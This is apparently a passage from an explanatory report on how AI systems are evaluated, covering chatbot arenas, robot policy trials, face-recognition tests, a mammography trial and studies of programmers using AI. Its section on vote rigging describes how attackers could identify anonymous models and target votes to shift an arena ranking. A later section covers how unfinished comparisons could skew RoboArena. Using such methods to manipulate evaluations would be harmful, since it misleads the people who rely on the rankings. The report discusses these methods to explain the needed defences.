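LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew they could test several versions at once. Both accounts could be true if the option was open to everyone but poorly advertised.

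Another dispute, over the share of open models, was mostly about definitions. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the arena, not the 8.8% it attributed to the audit. The 8.8% covers only models with fully open-source licences and excludes open-weight models such as Llama. The audit's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's total.

The rules have since changed, but not as much as the auditors wanted. They had asked the arena to publish the score of every version it tested and to limit private tests to perhaps three versions at a time. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several versions privately, and the only stated limit is the site's capacity. The arena also gives developers conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models.

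A model that went through private testing now has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. Fresh votes reduce the advantage from luck. If 3,000 votes from private testing still count, another 3,000 would cut that advantage roughly in half. A developer that launches a model early on the arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses what Meta did.

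The arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. In 2025, the auditors found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while the site listed only 47 as retired. Early retirement can affect a model's score because the mix of questions changes over time. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have a score based mostly on other languages. Readers can use the list to see which scores are old, but listing a model doesn't correct its score.

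The operators have found some biases themselves. In May 2026 they began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the developer whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena corrected for this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. If A is on the left and $\gamma$ is the advantage of that position, the formula becomes

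$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_B - \beta_A - \gamma}}$$

The program estimates both $\gamma$ and the ability scores from the votes. This works well for a bias that someone has noticed and can measure.

### A leaderboard with customers

Arena is now a large business. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). By June its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

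This gives Arena a conflict of interest that NIST did not have when it prepared DARPA's speech tests, because the companies Arena ranks are also natural customers for its evaluations. The 2025 audit does not show that payment affects anyone's rank, and it covers a period before most of this growth. Arena also has a commercial reason to protect its reputation, since few companies would pay for a test nobody trusted. It has published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can recalculate scores, but they can't check votes that Arena doesn't release.

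Many other leaderboards have more basic problems. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, studied 1,045 leaderboards for large AI models and identified eight types of recurring fault. While searching for leaderboards, they discarded 101 of the 429 pages they found on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, because the pages kept failing to run.

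### How few votes can change the order

When two models have nearly equal scores, a few votes can decide which ranks first. For a model that has won 1,500 of 3,000 contests against equally strong opponents, deleting nine losses would raise its score by about one point. Adding 100 false wins would raise it by about 11 points, the same gain that LMArena estimates for choosing the highest-scoring of 50 identical copies of a model.

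Studies of real arena data have found the same sensitivity. Sadeghi and colleagues cite one in which removing a tiny fraction of the votes changed the top-ranked model, and another showing that people could rig the rankings by targeting their votes. Models with nearly equal scores are therefore best treated as tied.

To rig the vote, an attacker must know which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a way to identify the model with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker can then vote for a chosen model, or against its rivals, whenever they appear. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to alter the leaderboard. The simulation had no defences, whereas the real site screens for bots and limits votes from each internet address. The result shows that an arena needs such defences, but it is not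 evidence that anyone has rigged the real site.

### What people are voting for

An audit can show that a company tested 27 versions or that one model appeared ten times as often as another, but not which model is better. A company that used every available advantage may still have the best model. Even an arena with perfectly fair rules would measure only what its voters like, and they may like a confident answer that is wrong.

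Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, says this happens often. It checked 500 of the arena's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that had invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The example is a fair warning, but 52% is hard to believe as an error rate for voters. If each vote named a winner, someone guessing at random would disagree with only about half of them. Many of the 500 may have been close calls or ties, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that amateur votes are unreliable.

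Even so, all eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed preferred arenas to fixed tests. They liked that the questions came from real users and that rankings could adapt as people's preferences changed. Some also found arena results easier to understand. One said, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%", whereas a gap in Arena scores corresponds directly to how often voters prefer one model to another.

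They did not think arenas were safe from manipulation, and five of the eight raised the possibility of rigged votes. Four wanted to know more about who was voting. That is reasonable, because the voters decide what the test covers as well as which model wins. Singh and colleagues point to one set of 33,000 arena conversations that had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A teacher of medieval literature would learn little about which model to use from a ranking based on those conversations.

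## Trials with physical robots

To compare two robot policies, someone has to be in the room to set out the objects, watch both attempts and put everything back in between. A visitor to a chatbot arena can compare two language models by asking a question and spending a minute reading the answers. The person running a robot trial also makes many choices that can change the score, and robotics researchers have only recently begun to agree on how to make them.

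### Setting up and judging a trial

The tester first has to decide where the objects start. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, five times each. One policy succeeded in 18 of its 25 trials and the other in 20. From three of the arrangements, both succeeded every time. From the other two, the policies' combined successes were 3 out of 10 trials and 5 out of 10. If the testers had used mostly easy arrangements for one policy and hard ones for the other, they would have seen a large difference that had little to do with the policies.

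Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend using the same arrangements of objects for every policy. The tester lays the live camera picture over a photograph of the intended scene and moves the objects until the two match. The policies should take turns, as they did in Black and colleagues' drawer test, and the tester shouldn't know which policy is running. The people who recorded the training demonstrations should be kept away from the testing, because they know how to set up a scene so that the robot does well.

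The tester also needs a definition of success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that the person who designed the behaviour write the definition and that somebody else apply it, since this makes gaps in the definition easier to spot. People could disagree about whether the ice-pouring robot's run meets the definition "poured the ice into the sink", but the run clearly fails if the definition also requires the robot to put the cup down without tipping it over.

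A good definition of success can settle arguments within a laboratory, but its results still aren't comparable with those of laboratories that define success differently. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the survey of work on multi-fingered robot hands, found a success criterion in 98 of 113 papers, and no two were the same. One paper counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation. Only 70 of the papers gave the number of trials behind a success rate. Both counts may be somewhat low, because the survey could have missed details that the papers reported.

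Two policies with nearly the same success rate can also fail in different ways. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a robot move an energy bar onto a tray. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the other in 14. In six of the first policy's seven failures, the robot missed the bar or dropped it. With the second policy, the robot picked up the bar every time, but in the six failures it then put the bar in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. To record such differences, the testers answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot picked up the object or hit anything. This takes little extra time, since someone has to watch the robot anyway.

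A program can answer some of these questions. Suppose a laboratory wants the robot's hand to stay clear of the table while it pushes a bowl. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write this as

$$\Box\big((\text{contact} > 100) \rightarrow (z > 0.25)\big)$$

The square means "at all times", $\text{contact}$ is a reading from a touch sensor, and $z$ is the height of the hand. A program can check the rule on every run and calculate the margin by which the robot kept or broke it. This works only for things that sensors measure, so a person usually still has to judge whether the pancake landed on the plate.

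### How much of a result is noise?

Kress-Gazit and colleagues complained in 2024 that papers often report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting positions or what counted as success. Kress-Gazit also co-wrote the Toyota team's 2025 study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues). On the study's website, the team warned that many papers "may be" measuring statistical noise. They based this on common sample sizes and did not repeat other people's experiments.

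With 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for a robot's success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, according to Barreiros and colleagues. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies use even fewer trials, perhaps 20 to 40.

A laboratory that can't afford more trials can at least report how uncertain it is. Kress-Gazit and colleagues do this with Bayesian statistics. They begin by treating every true success rate $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the relative probability of each value is

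$$p^{s}(1-p)^{f}$$

In one comparison of two robot policies on a pancake task, the first succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and the second in 11 of 17 (65%). Comparing the probability distributions for their true success rates gives an 11% chance that the second policy is actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, there would be almost no chance of that. A success percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of trials.

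### Toyota's 1,800 trials

The Toyota study is a good example of careful practice. Barreiros and colleagues tested whether a robot does better at a task if its policy has first learned from hundreds of other tasks. They trained policies on almost 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained them further on the task in question (fine-tuning), and compared them with policies trained on that task alone. They ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

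For each bundle of trials, the testers used a picture overlay to set up one starting arrangement, then ran each policy once in random order, restoring the scene after every run. They did not know which policy was running. Each policy had 50 trials on each real task and about 200 on each simulated one. The team tried to choose tasks with a success rate of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see.

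Other staff then checked the testers' answers for about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, a total that includes earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the testers about success in 2.3% of runs and about individual questions in 6.3%. Errors of that size are small compared with the sampling error in 50 trials.

The team also had to account for making several comparisons, since each one is another chance to find a difference by luck. Comparing every pair of $k$ policies takes $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. For three policies, the team divided its 5% risk of a false positive equally among the three pairs, allowing about 1.7% for each.

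The policies with broad training did better on average across tasks, both in simulation and on real robots, but the results for individual tasks were less clear. Among tasks included in the broad training, these policies were clearly better on two of three real tasks and only three of 16 simulated ones, even with 200 trials each. When the testers changed the conditions from those in training, the difference became clear on ten of the 16 simulated tasks. A study with 20 trials per task would probably have missed many of these differences.

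Scoring partial progress also helped distinguish the policies. On five long real-world tasks that were new to the policies, such as coring and slicing an apple, success rates distinguished the two kinds of policy on two tasks, while the share of steps completed distinguished them on four. In another test, which involved setting a breakfast table, a broadly trained policy that had seen only 15% of the demonstrations got further than a single-task policy that had seen them all.

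Careful trials can show that one policy beat another without showing why. After the tests, Barreiros and colleagues found that they had scaled the training data incorrectly, which may have hurt the broadly trained policy when it ran without fine-tuning. In one simulated task, a fine-tuned policy failed to leave its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. The researchers also tested specific trained copies of each policy, so their margins of error don't cover how much results would vary if the policies were retrained.

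Sandhu and colleagues reported a manual rate of 14.8 trials an hour. At that rate, 1,800 trials would take one robot station about 120 hours, and Toyota's longer tasks surely took more time. Few laboratories are likely to run that many trials for every paper.

### One organiser testing everyone

If an organiser tests every team's program, the teams don't each have to build the same test. The roboticist Chris Paxton tried this at Meta with the HomeRobot contest and describes it in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* (2026). A robot had to find a named object in a home, pick it up and carry it to another place. Teams sent in their programs, and the organisers ran them in simulated homes that the teams could not alter. The organisers would then test the best programs in a real apartment that Meta had built for the purpose.

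About 60 teams entered, but the organisers tested only three in the apartment, and only briefly. Paxton calls the contest a "middling success". The organisers spent much of their time fixing the simulator. The task was also too hard for most learned policies, and a more traditional system that used learning only to recognise objects won both in simulation and in the apartment. The robot cost $25,000, and Paxton would now choose one costing less than a tenth as much, so that teams could buy it and run the test at home.

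### RoboArena and the choice of tasks

RoboArena instead shares the testing among the laboratories that use it. In the original study, evaluators at seven universities used the same model of robot arm, mounted on a movable table with standard cameras. A central server gave an evaluator two unnamed policies. The evaluator arranged a scene, typed an instruction, and ran both policies from the same starting positions. They then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, named the better one, and explained the choice.

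Atreya and colleagues let evaluators choose the tasks because laboratories can't accurately reproduce one another's scenes. Paired tests don't require them to, since conditions only need to match within each pair. Letting evaluators choose also produced hundreds of different instructions, which helps test policies that are supposed to work anywhere. Evaluators can move to harder tasks as policies improve, which should delay saturation.

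It does make the ranking harder to calculate. The Bradley–Terry formula used for chatbots treats every comparison as the same contest, but a very difficult task may defeat both policies and reveal nothing about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that there are several hidden types of task, and use

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr)$$

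where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The overall ability of policy A is $\theta_A$, its particular strength at task type $t$ is $\psi_{A,t}$, the difficulty of that type is $\tau_t$, and the share of comparisons that involve it is $\nu_t$. Each term is in effect the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, A alone succeeds in 30% of comparisons and B alone in 20%. On a task where the rates are 6% and 5%, these figures are only 5.7% and 4.7%, so most comparisons say very little. A program estimates all of these values from the evaluators' preferences.

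The study collected 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. Atreya and colleagues then ranked the policies by their average progress to get a reference ranking. The paired comparisons came closer to this ranking than a conventional fixed test with 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

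This comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking used the same tasks as the paired comparisons and included the same runs, while the fixed test used other tasks. The result is good evidence that 17 fixed tasks are a poor guide to how well policies perform on the much wider range of tasks that evaluators choose, but weaker evidence that RoboArena's ranking would hold if other people chose the tasks.

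### Unfinished evaluations

A team earns one credit for each RoboArena comparison it runs and can spend that credit on a comparison that includes its own policy. Atreya and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had not tested the system against evaluators who tried to distort the results. They also thought developers were less likely to over-optimise for the ranking while robot policies were still so limited.

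By June 2026, a high rank was valuable to a company. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported that a policy from Nvidia had led for two days when the startup Spirit AI overtook it, with 1,924 points to Nvidia's 1,881. Spirit AI announced a 1.5 billion yuan ($222 million) funding round on the same day.

That month, Karl Pertsch (2026) wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that RoboArena's maintainers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and had taken steps to protect the ranking. According to Paxton, some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often didn't complete their assigned comparisons. The leaderboard now marks policies with few results, and Paxton noted that Spirit AI's policy ranked near the top with low confidence. The mark means that a rank is uncertain, not that anyone cheated.

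Unfinished comparisons can distort a ranking if evaluators abandon losses more often than wins. If two policies are equally good but evaluators abandon 22% of the comparisons that one of them is losing, that policy will win about 56% of the completed comparisons. On the usual scale for such scores, that win rate corresponds to a lead of about 43 points.

Hiding the policies' names should prevent this, but teams in RoboArena run their policies on their own servers, which lets companies keep their models private. A team that also acts as an evaluator could therefore notice when its own server is in use. It is unclear whether any team took advantage of this.

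### RoboColosseum's paid operators

RoboColosseum, which published its first results in November 2026, hires its testers. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboColosseum* that students and volunteers can't sustain large-scale testing alongside their other work. The project employed up to 30 full-time operators, who ran 5,699 paired comparisons in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, parks, food courts and factories.

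The study tested five VLAs (robot policies built on models of images and text) and three general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). In the Open Track, operators chose the tasks, much as in RoboArena, and no system had trained on them. In the Fine-tune Track, each VLA trained on the same 100 demonstrations of a task and then attempted it 25 times. There were five tasks for each of four robots: a cheap arm (the SO-101), the Franka arm that RoboArena uses, a two-armed robot (the Bimanual-YAM) and a humanoid (the Unitree G1). The table ranks the VLAs by average progress after this training.

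| Robot | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | MolmoAct2 | LingBot-VLA v2 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Franka | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bimanual-YAM | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Unitree G1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum of ranks | 8 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 16 |

Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if they are identical. For $m$ rankings of $n$ policies,

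$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $S$ adds up the squared differences between each sum of ranks and their average. Here the average is 12, $S$ is 38, and $W$ is 0.24. Nguyen and colleagues call this weak agreement, which is generous, because four random rankings would average 0.25.

The humanoid accounts for much of the disagreement. No policy completed any of the humanoid's tasks, so the ranking on that robot depends entirely on partial progress. Without the humanoid, $W$ rises to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings. With only five policies, even the higher value could easily be due to chance. The tasks also differed from robot to robot, so the study can't separate the effect of the robot from that of the tasks.

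Rankings also changed between the tracks. On the Franka arm, π0.5 was last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second to last. Only three of the ten pairs of VLAs kept their order on the Franka, four on the cheap arm and six on the two-armed robot. Some of these changes may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each, about 85% of pairs kept their order on the Franka and the two-armed robot, but only 59% did on the cheap arm, where chance alone would give 50%. The tracks also used different tasks, model versions and scoring methods. Open Track rank may still be a poor guide for a buyer choosing a model to train for one job.

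The general AI models did surprisingly well against the vision-language-action models (VLAs). In 901 comparisons, the general model made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and 242 were ties. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 made 12.1 percentage points more progress than the VLAs and GPT-6 Astra made 11.0 points more, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

This result reflects the weakness of the VLAs as much as the strength of the general models. No system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any of the six categories, such as stacking or using tools. Across all the systems, success fell from 30.7% on the tasks that operators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. The general models were not tested in the Fine-tune Track, where π0.5 completed 93.6% of its trials on the two-armed robot, so they have matched specialised policies only on tasks that neither had practised.

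Several of RoboColosseum's authors also helped develop MolmoAct2, which had the highest estimated score of any VLA in all six Open Track categories. For two of the robots, the Open Track versions of the policies had trained on datasets released with MolmoAct2. The operators didn't know which system they were judging, which should prevent favouritism, but blinding can't correct for an advantage in the training data.

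Nguyen and colleagues estimate that about 1,100 randomly chosen comparisons are enough to put 90% of pairs in the same order as the final ranking, and that about 4,800 are needed for 95%. Since 4,800 is over four fifths of all the data, high agreement with the final ranking is partly inevitable. They could reach 90% with 400 to 500 comparisons by concentrating on pairs whose order was still uncertain, which could save weeks of work in trials with robots.

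### Does simulation predict real trials?

Simulated trials could replace most physical trials if they predicted the results. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites performance drops of 24–30% when policies trained in simulation move to real robots. In the Toyota study, however, real robots did better than simulated ones at turning a mug upright and at putting a kiwi in the centre of a table. The team could not explain the kiwi result, but the simulator had probably stopped the mug trials too early, since stopping the real trials at the same point gave a similarly low success rate.

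A simulator with the wrong success rates may still rank policies correctly. One measure of ranking error is the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time on real robots. A simulator that swaps the top two has a violation of $(10+10+0)/3$, or about 7 points. One that puts the worst policy first has a violation of $(40+30+40)/3$, or about 37 points. Swapping nearly equal policies adds little to the measure, which is sensible because confusing them does little harm.

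RoboLab is a simulator run by NVIDIA. Its developers tested policies trained only on real-world data, so that no policy could score well just by learning the simulator's peculiarities. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, which supports using RoboLab to choose between policies but doesn't show how often the chosen policy would succeed in a real kitchen.

Badithela and colleagues have a method for estimating the real success rate from a mixture of trials. They run many simulated trials and repeat a few of them on the real robot with the same objects and starting positions. In the simplest version, with $N$ simulated trials and $n$ matched pairs, the estimate is

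$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

where $f$ is the simulated result and $Y$ the real one. The second part corrects the simulator's average error. If a policy succeeds in 70% of the simulated trials, and in the matched pairs it succeeds 65% of the time in simulation and 50% in reality, the estimate is $70 - 15$, or 55%.

The correction has its own uncertainty, which is small only if the simulated robot tends to succeed and fail on the same trials as the real one. If real and simulated results have the same variance, their correlation must exceed about 0.5 before the method beats using the real trials alone. A simulator could rank policies perfectly and still not meet this requirement. Badithela and colleagues saved 20–25% of the real trials in their experiments, but in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to save any. At present, simulation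 can reduce the number of real trials but can't replace them.

### Does robotics need one common test?

Yang, Eppner and colleagues call the lack of a standard, scalable test for transferring policies from simulation to reality a "critical bottleneck". They cite MMLU as an example of what shared tests did for language models. The opposite view is that varied local trials keep robotics from becoming too narrow. Paxton leans toward this view in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, arguing that tasks from many people help prevent overfitting, which was a perennial problem in computer vision.

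The 98 different definitions of success are the best evidence that a common test is needed. When every laboratory chooses its own task and definition of success, nobody can tell whether a 90% success rate in one paper is better than 70% in another. Variety can also help teams exaggerate their results, since, as Paxton points out, there are now so many simulated benchmarks that a team can pick the ones on which its policy does best.

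Existing common tests in robotics can be misleading. On LIBERO, a program that copied demonstrations scored above 90%. RoboColosseum's results suggest that a standard test on one robot would also be misleading, since the winner on the Franka arm came fourth on the humanoid. If publication depended on such a test, researchers would have good reason to improve performance on five tasks with one arm.

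Varying the scenes and tasks makes a test difficult to practise for, but it doesn't make the evaluators honest, as RoboArena's maintainers discovered. It also makes failures harder to explain. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that when evaluators change the scene and the task together, they can't isolate the effect of a single factor such as the camera angle. Researchers still need small controlled experiments to measure such effects.

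The two views can be reconciled, because laboratories can share a procedure without sharing the tasks. RoboArena and RoboColosseum both fix the type of robot, the blinding and the form of the scores, but leave the scene open. This seems the most promising approach for general-purpose robots, though it needs funding. Singapore's National Robotics Programme funded RoboColosseum, much as DARPA once paid for shared speech tests, and the organisers have promised academic laboratories and partners 10,000 hours of free testing. The Fine-tune Track is more like a traditional benchmark, because its demonstrations are public and developers can practise its 20 tasks as much as they like. That kind of practice isn't possible when an operator sets up a new scene later, for example in a food court.

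## Evidence from real use

Even in a careful robot trial, someone chooses the tasks and conditions. When a warehouse, hospital or software company uses a system, the tasks come from its ordinary work, whether or not they would make a good test, and the results matter to people who don't follow benchmarks.

Some evidence that people call "real-world" comes from benchmarks rather than from observing real use. The US government's face recognition tests and several recent tests of language models are benchmarks built from real photographs or real jobs. They leave out whatever can't be stored in a file, such as a client changing their mind halfway through a job.

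### Robots in warehouses and homes

In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed how well autonomous robots could do 14 tasks. It left out robots that follow a script or that a person steers, which excludes most robots in industry. It placed each task on a five-stage scale.

| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
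| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the skills and are fairly reliable in controlled surroundings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
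| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and have proved their value | Picking warehouse items; navigating under water |

Robots now do four of the 14 tasks outside the laboratory, and only one of these, warehouse picking, consists mainly of handling objects. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks books, bottles and bags of sweets from storage pods at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't manage an item. Epoch AI estimates that such robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. In 2015, the best robot in Amazon's first picking contest had a failure rate of 16%.

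A warehouse robot that handles 400 items an hour would fail four times an hour if it were 99% reliable, and once every two and a half hours if it were 99.9% reliable. If a robot makes $n$ attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Supporting a claim of 99% therefore takes at least 300 attempts, even if none fail, and supporting 99.9% takes 3,000. The 50 trials per task that a laboratory might run are too few to support either claim, but a busy warehouse robot would make more than 3,000 attempts in a working day.

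Companies publish very little of this data. Epoch AI got its figure for warehouses from interviews with roboticists. It found no official figures for underwater robots, so it inferred from years of commercial use that their reliability must be well above 99%. The inference is reasonable but could be wrong, because a company may keep using a robot that often needs rescuing if the rescue is cheap. Wheeled robots still deliver food, for example, even though they occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road.

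Household robots are much less reliable. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items like jeans. On difficult tasks from a "Robot Olympics" challenge, its robots averaged about 52% success. Epoch AI thinks much of the difference comes from the surroundings, since a company can arrange a warehouse around its robots, while a home keeps changing. Most demonstrations also use robots that have trained on one task in one place.

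Success in real use can also be misleading if the work is easy, because it is little evidence that a robot can do harder work. DYNA Robotics says its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% were good enough to accept. Epoch AI still rates laundry as being at the laboratory stage, because towels are all much alike and a household also has sweaters and sheets.

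### Face recognition at NIST

NIST, the agency that prepared DARPA's speech tests, has also tested face recognition for many years. In its identification test, a program receives a photograph of a face and searches a large gallery for the same person. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* explains that developers, most of them companies, send compiled software, which NIST runs without seeing how it works. The images in the round it covers included police mugshots, profile views and webcam photographs. An earlier round used more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

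A program can make two kinds of error. It can miss a person who is in the gallery, or it can return a match for someone who isn't. The program gives every possible match a score and reports only those above a threshold $T$, so its miss rate is

$$\text{miss rate}(T) = \frac{\text{searches that fail to return the right person above } T}{\text{searches for people who are in the gallery}}$$

Lowering $T$ reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a miss rate means little unless the tester also fixes the false alarm rate. By this measure, the best programs miss very few searches. One from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

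NIST's test is a benchmark with a public ranking, but it has two advantages over ImageNet. Developers never receive the test photographs, whereas ImageNet's competitors had the pictures and lacked only the labels. The photographs also resemble the ones that buyers have, so a government choosing software for its airports can look up how often each program fails to match a visa photograph to one from a border camera. NIST (2020), which was then updating its results about once a month, described them as useful for judging absolute capability as well as for comparing programs.

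Tests on stored photographs still can't show whether tired travellers look into the camera, or what an officer does after a false match. Companies also advertise their NIST ranks, much as language model developers advertise their benchmark ranks. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA announced that it had placed first in searches of a gallery of 12 million people (ID Tech Wire, *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026). Even a middling rank can make news, as in Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*, which is about a program that rose from 289th place to 178th.

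### A randomised trial of breast screening

Medical researchers have gone further and measured what happens to patients. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard. In the other group, an AI program first scored the X-rays from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read X-rays scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

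The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

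The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse. It narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with an interval cancer rate up to 18% higher. The data are also compatible with no difference, so the trial did not establish that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12%, as AusDoc's headline said.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, did improve significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. If $D$ is the number of cancers found at screening and $I$ the number of interval cancers, then

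$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{D}{D+I}$$

Working backwards gives a $D$ of about 338 with AI and 262 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a matching 29% increase in detected cancers. So with AI, radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the others may have been going to appear later, in which case finding them early could save lives. Some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have done any harm. Sensitivity goes up in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish between them.

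The gain in efficiency is clearer. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Hospitals and health regulators have good reasons to want a trial like this. A benchmark of stored X-rays can show how often a program agrees with known diagnoses, but in a clinic the program changes how people work. A radiologist may trust a low score too readily, and a patient can't notice the mistake until the cancer has grown. Buyers also want to know how many misses and false alarms to expect among ordinary women, few of whom have cancer, while test collections often contain a much larger share of cancers. But evidence this good is rare even in medicine. AusDoc calls the trial a world first and describes the program as commercially available, so hospitals could probably buy it before anyone knew these results.

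### Programmers with and without AI

The nearest equivalent for language models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. They then recorded how long the task took, including time spent on any changes that other developers asked for.

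The team measured time because an AI can easily increase the amount of code without increasing what the code does. It defined the effect of AI as

$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

The programmers took an estimated 19% longer with AI, so a job that would take 100 minutes without it took about 119. They had predicted 76 minutes, and after the study they still thought the job had taken about 80. Economists and machine learning experts had guessed 61 or 62.

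The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been trivial. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result might not apply to later models or to less familiar projects. The more lasting finding is that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points. Models of that period did well on software benchmarks, but the benchmark tasks were mostly self-contained, and a program marked the answers. The projects in the trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality rules.

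In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because the coin toss might bar them from using AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

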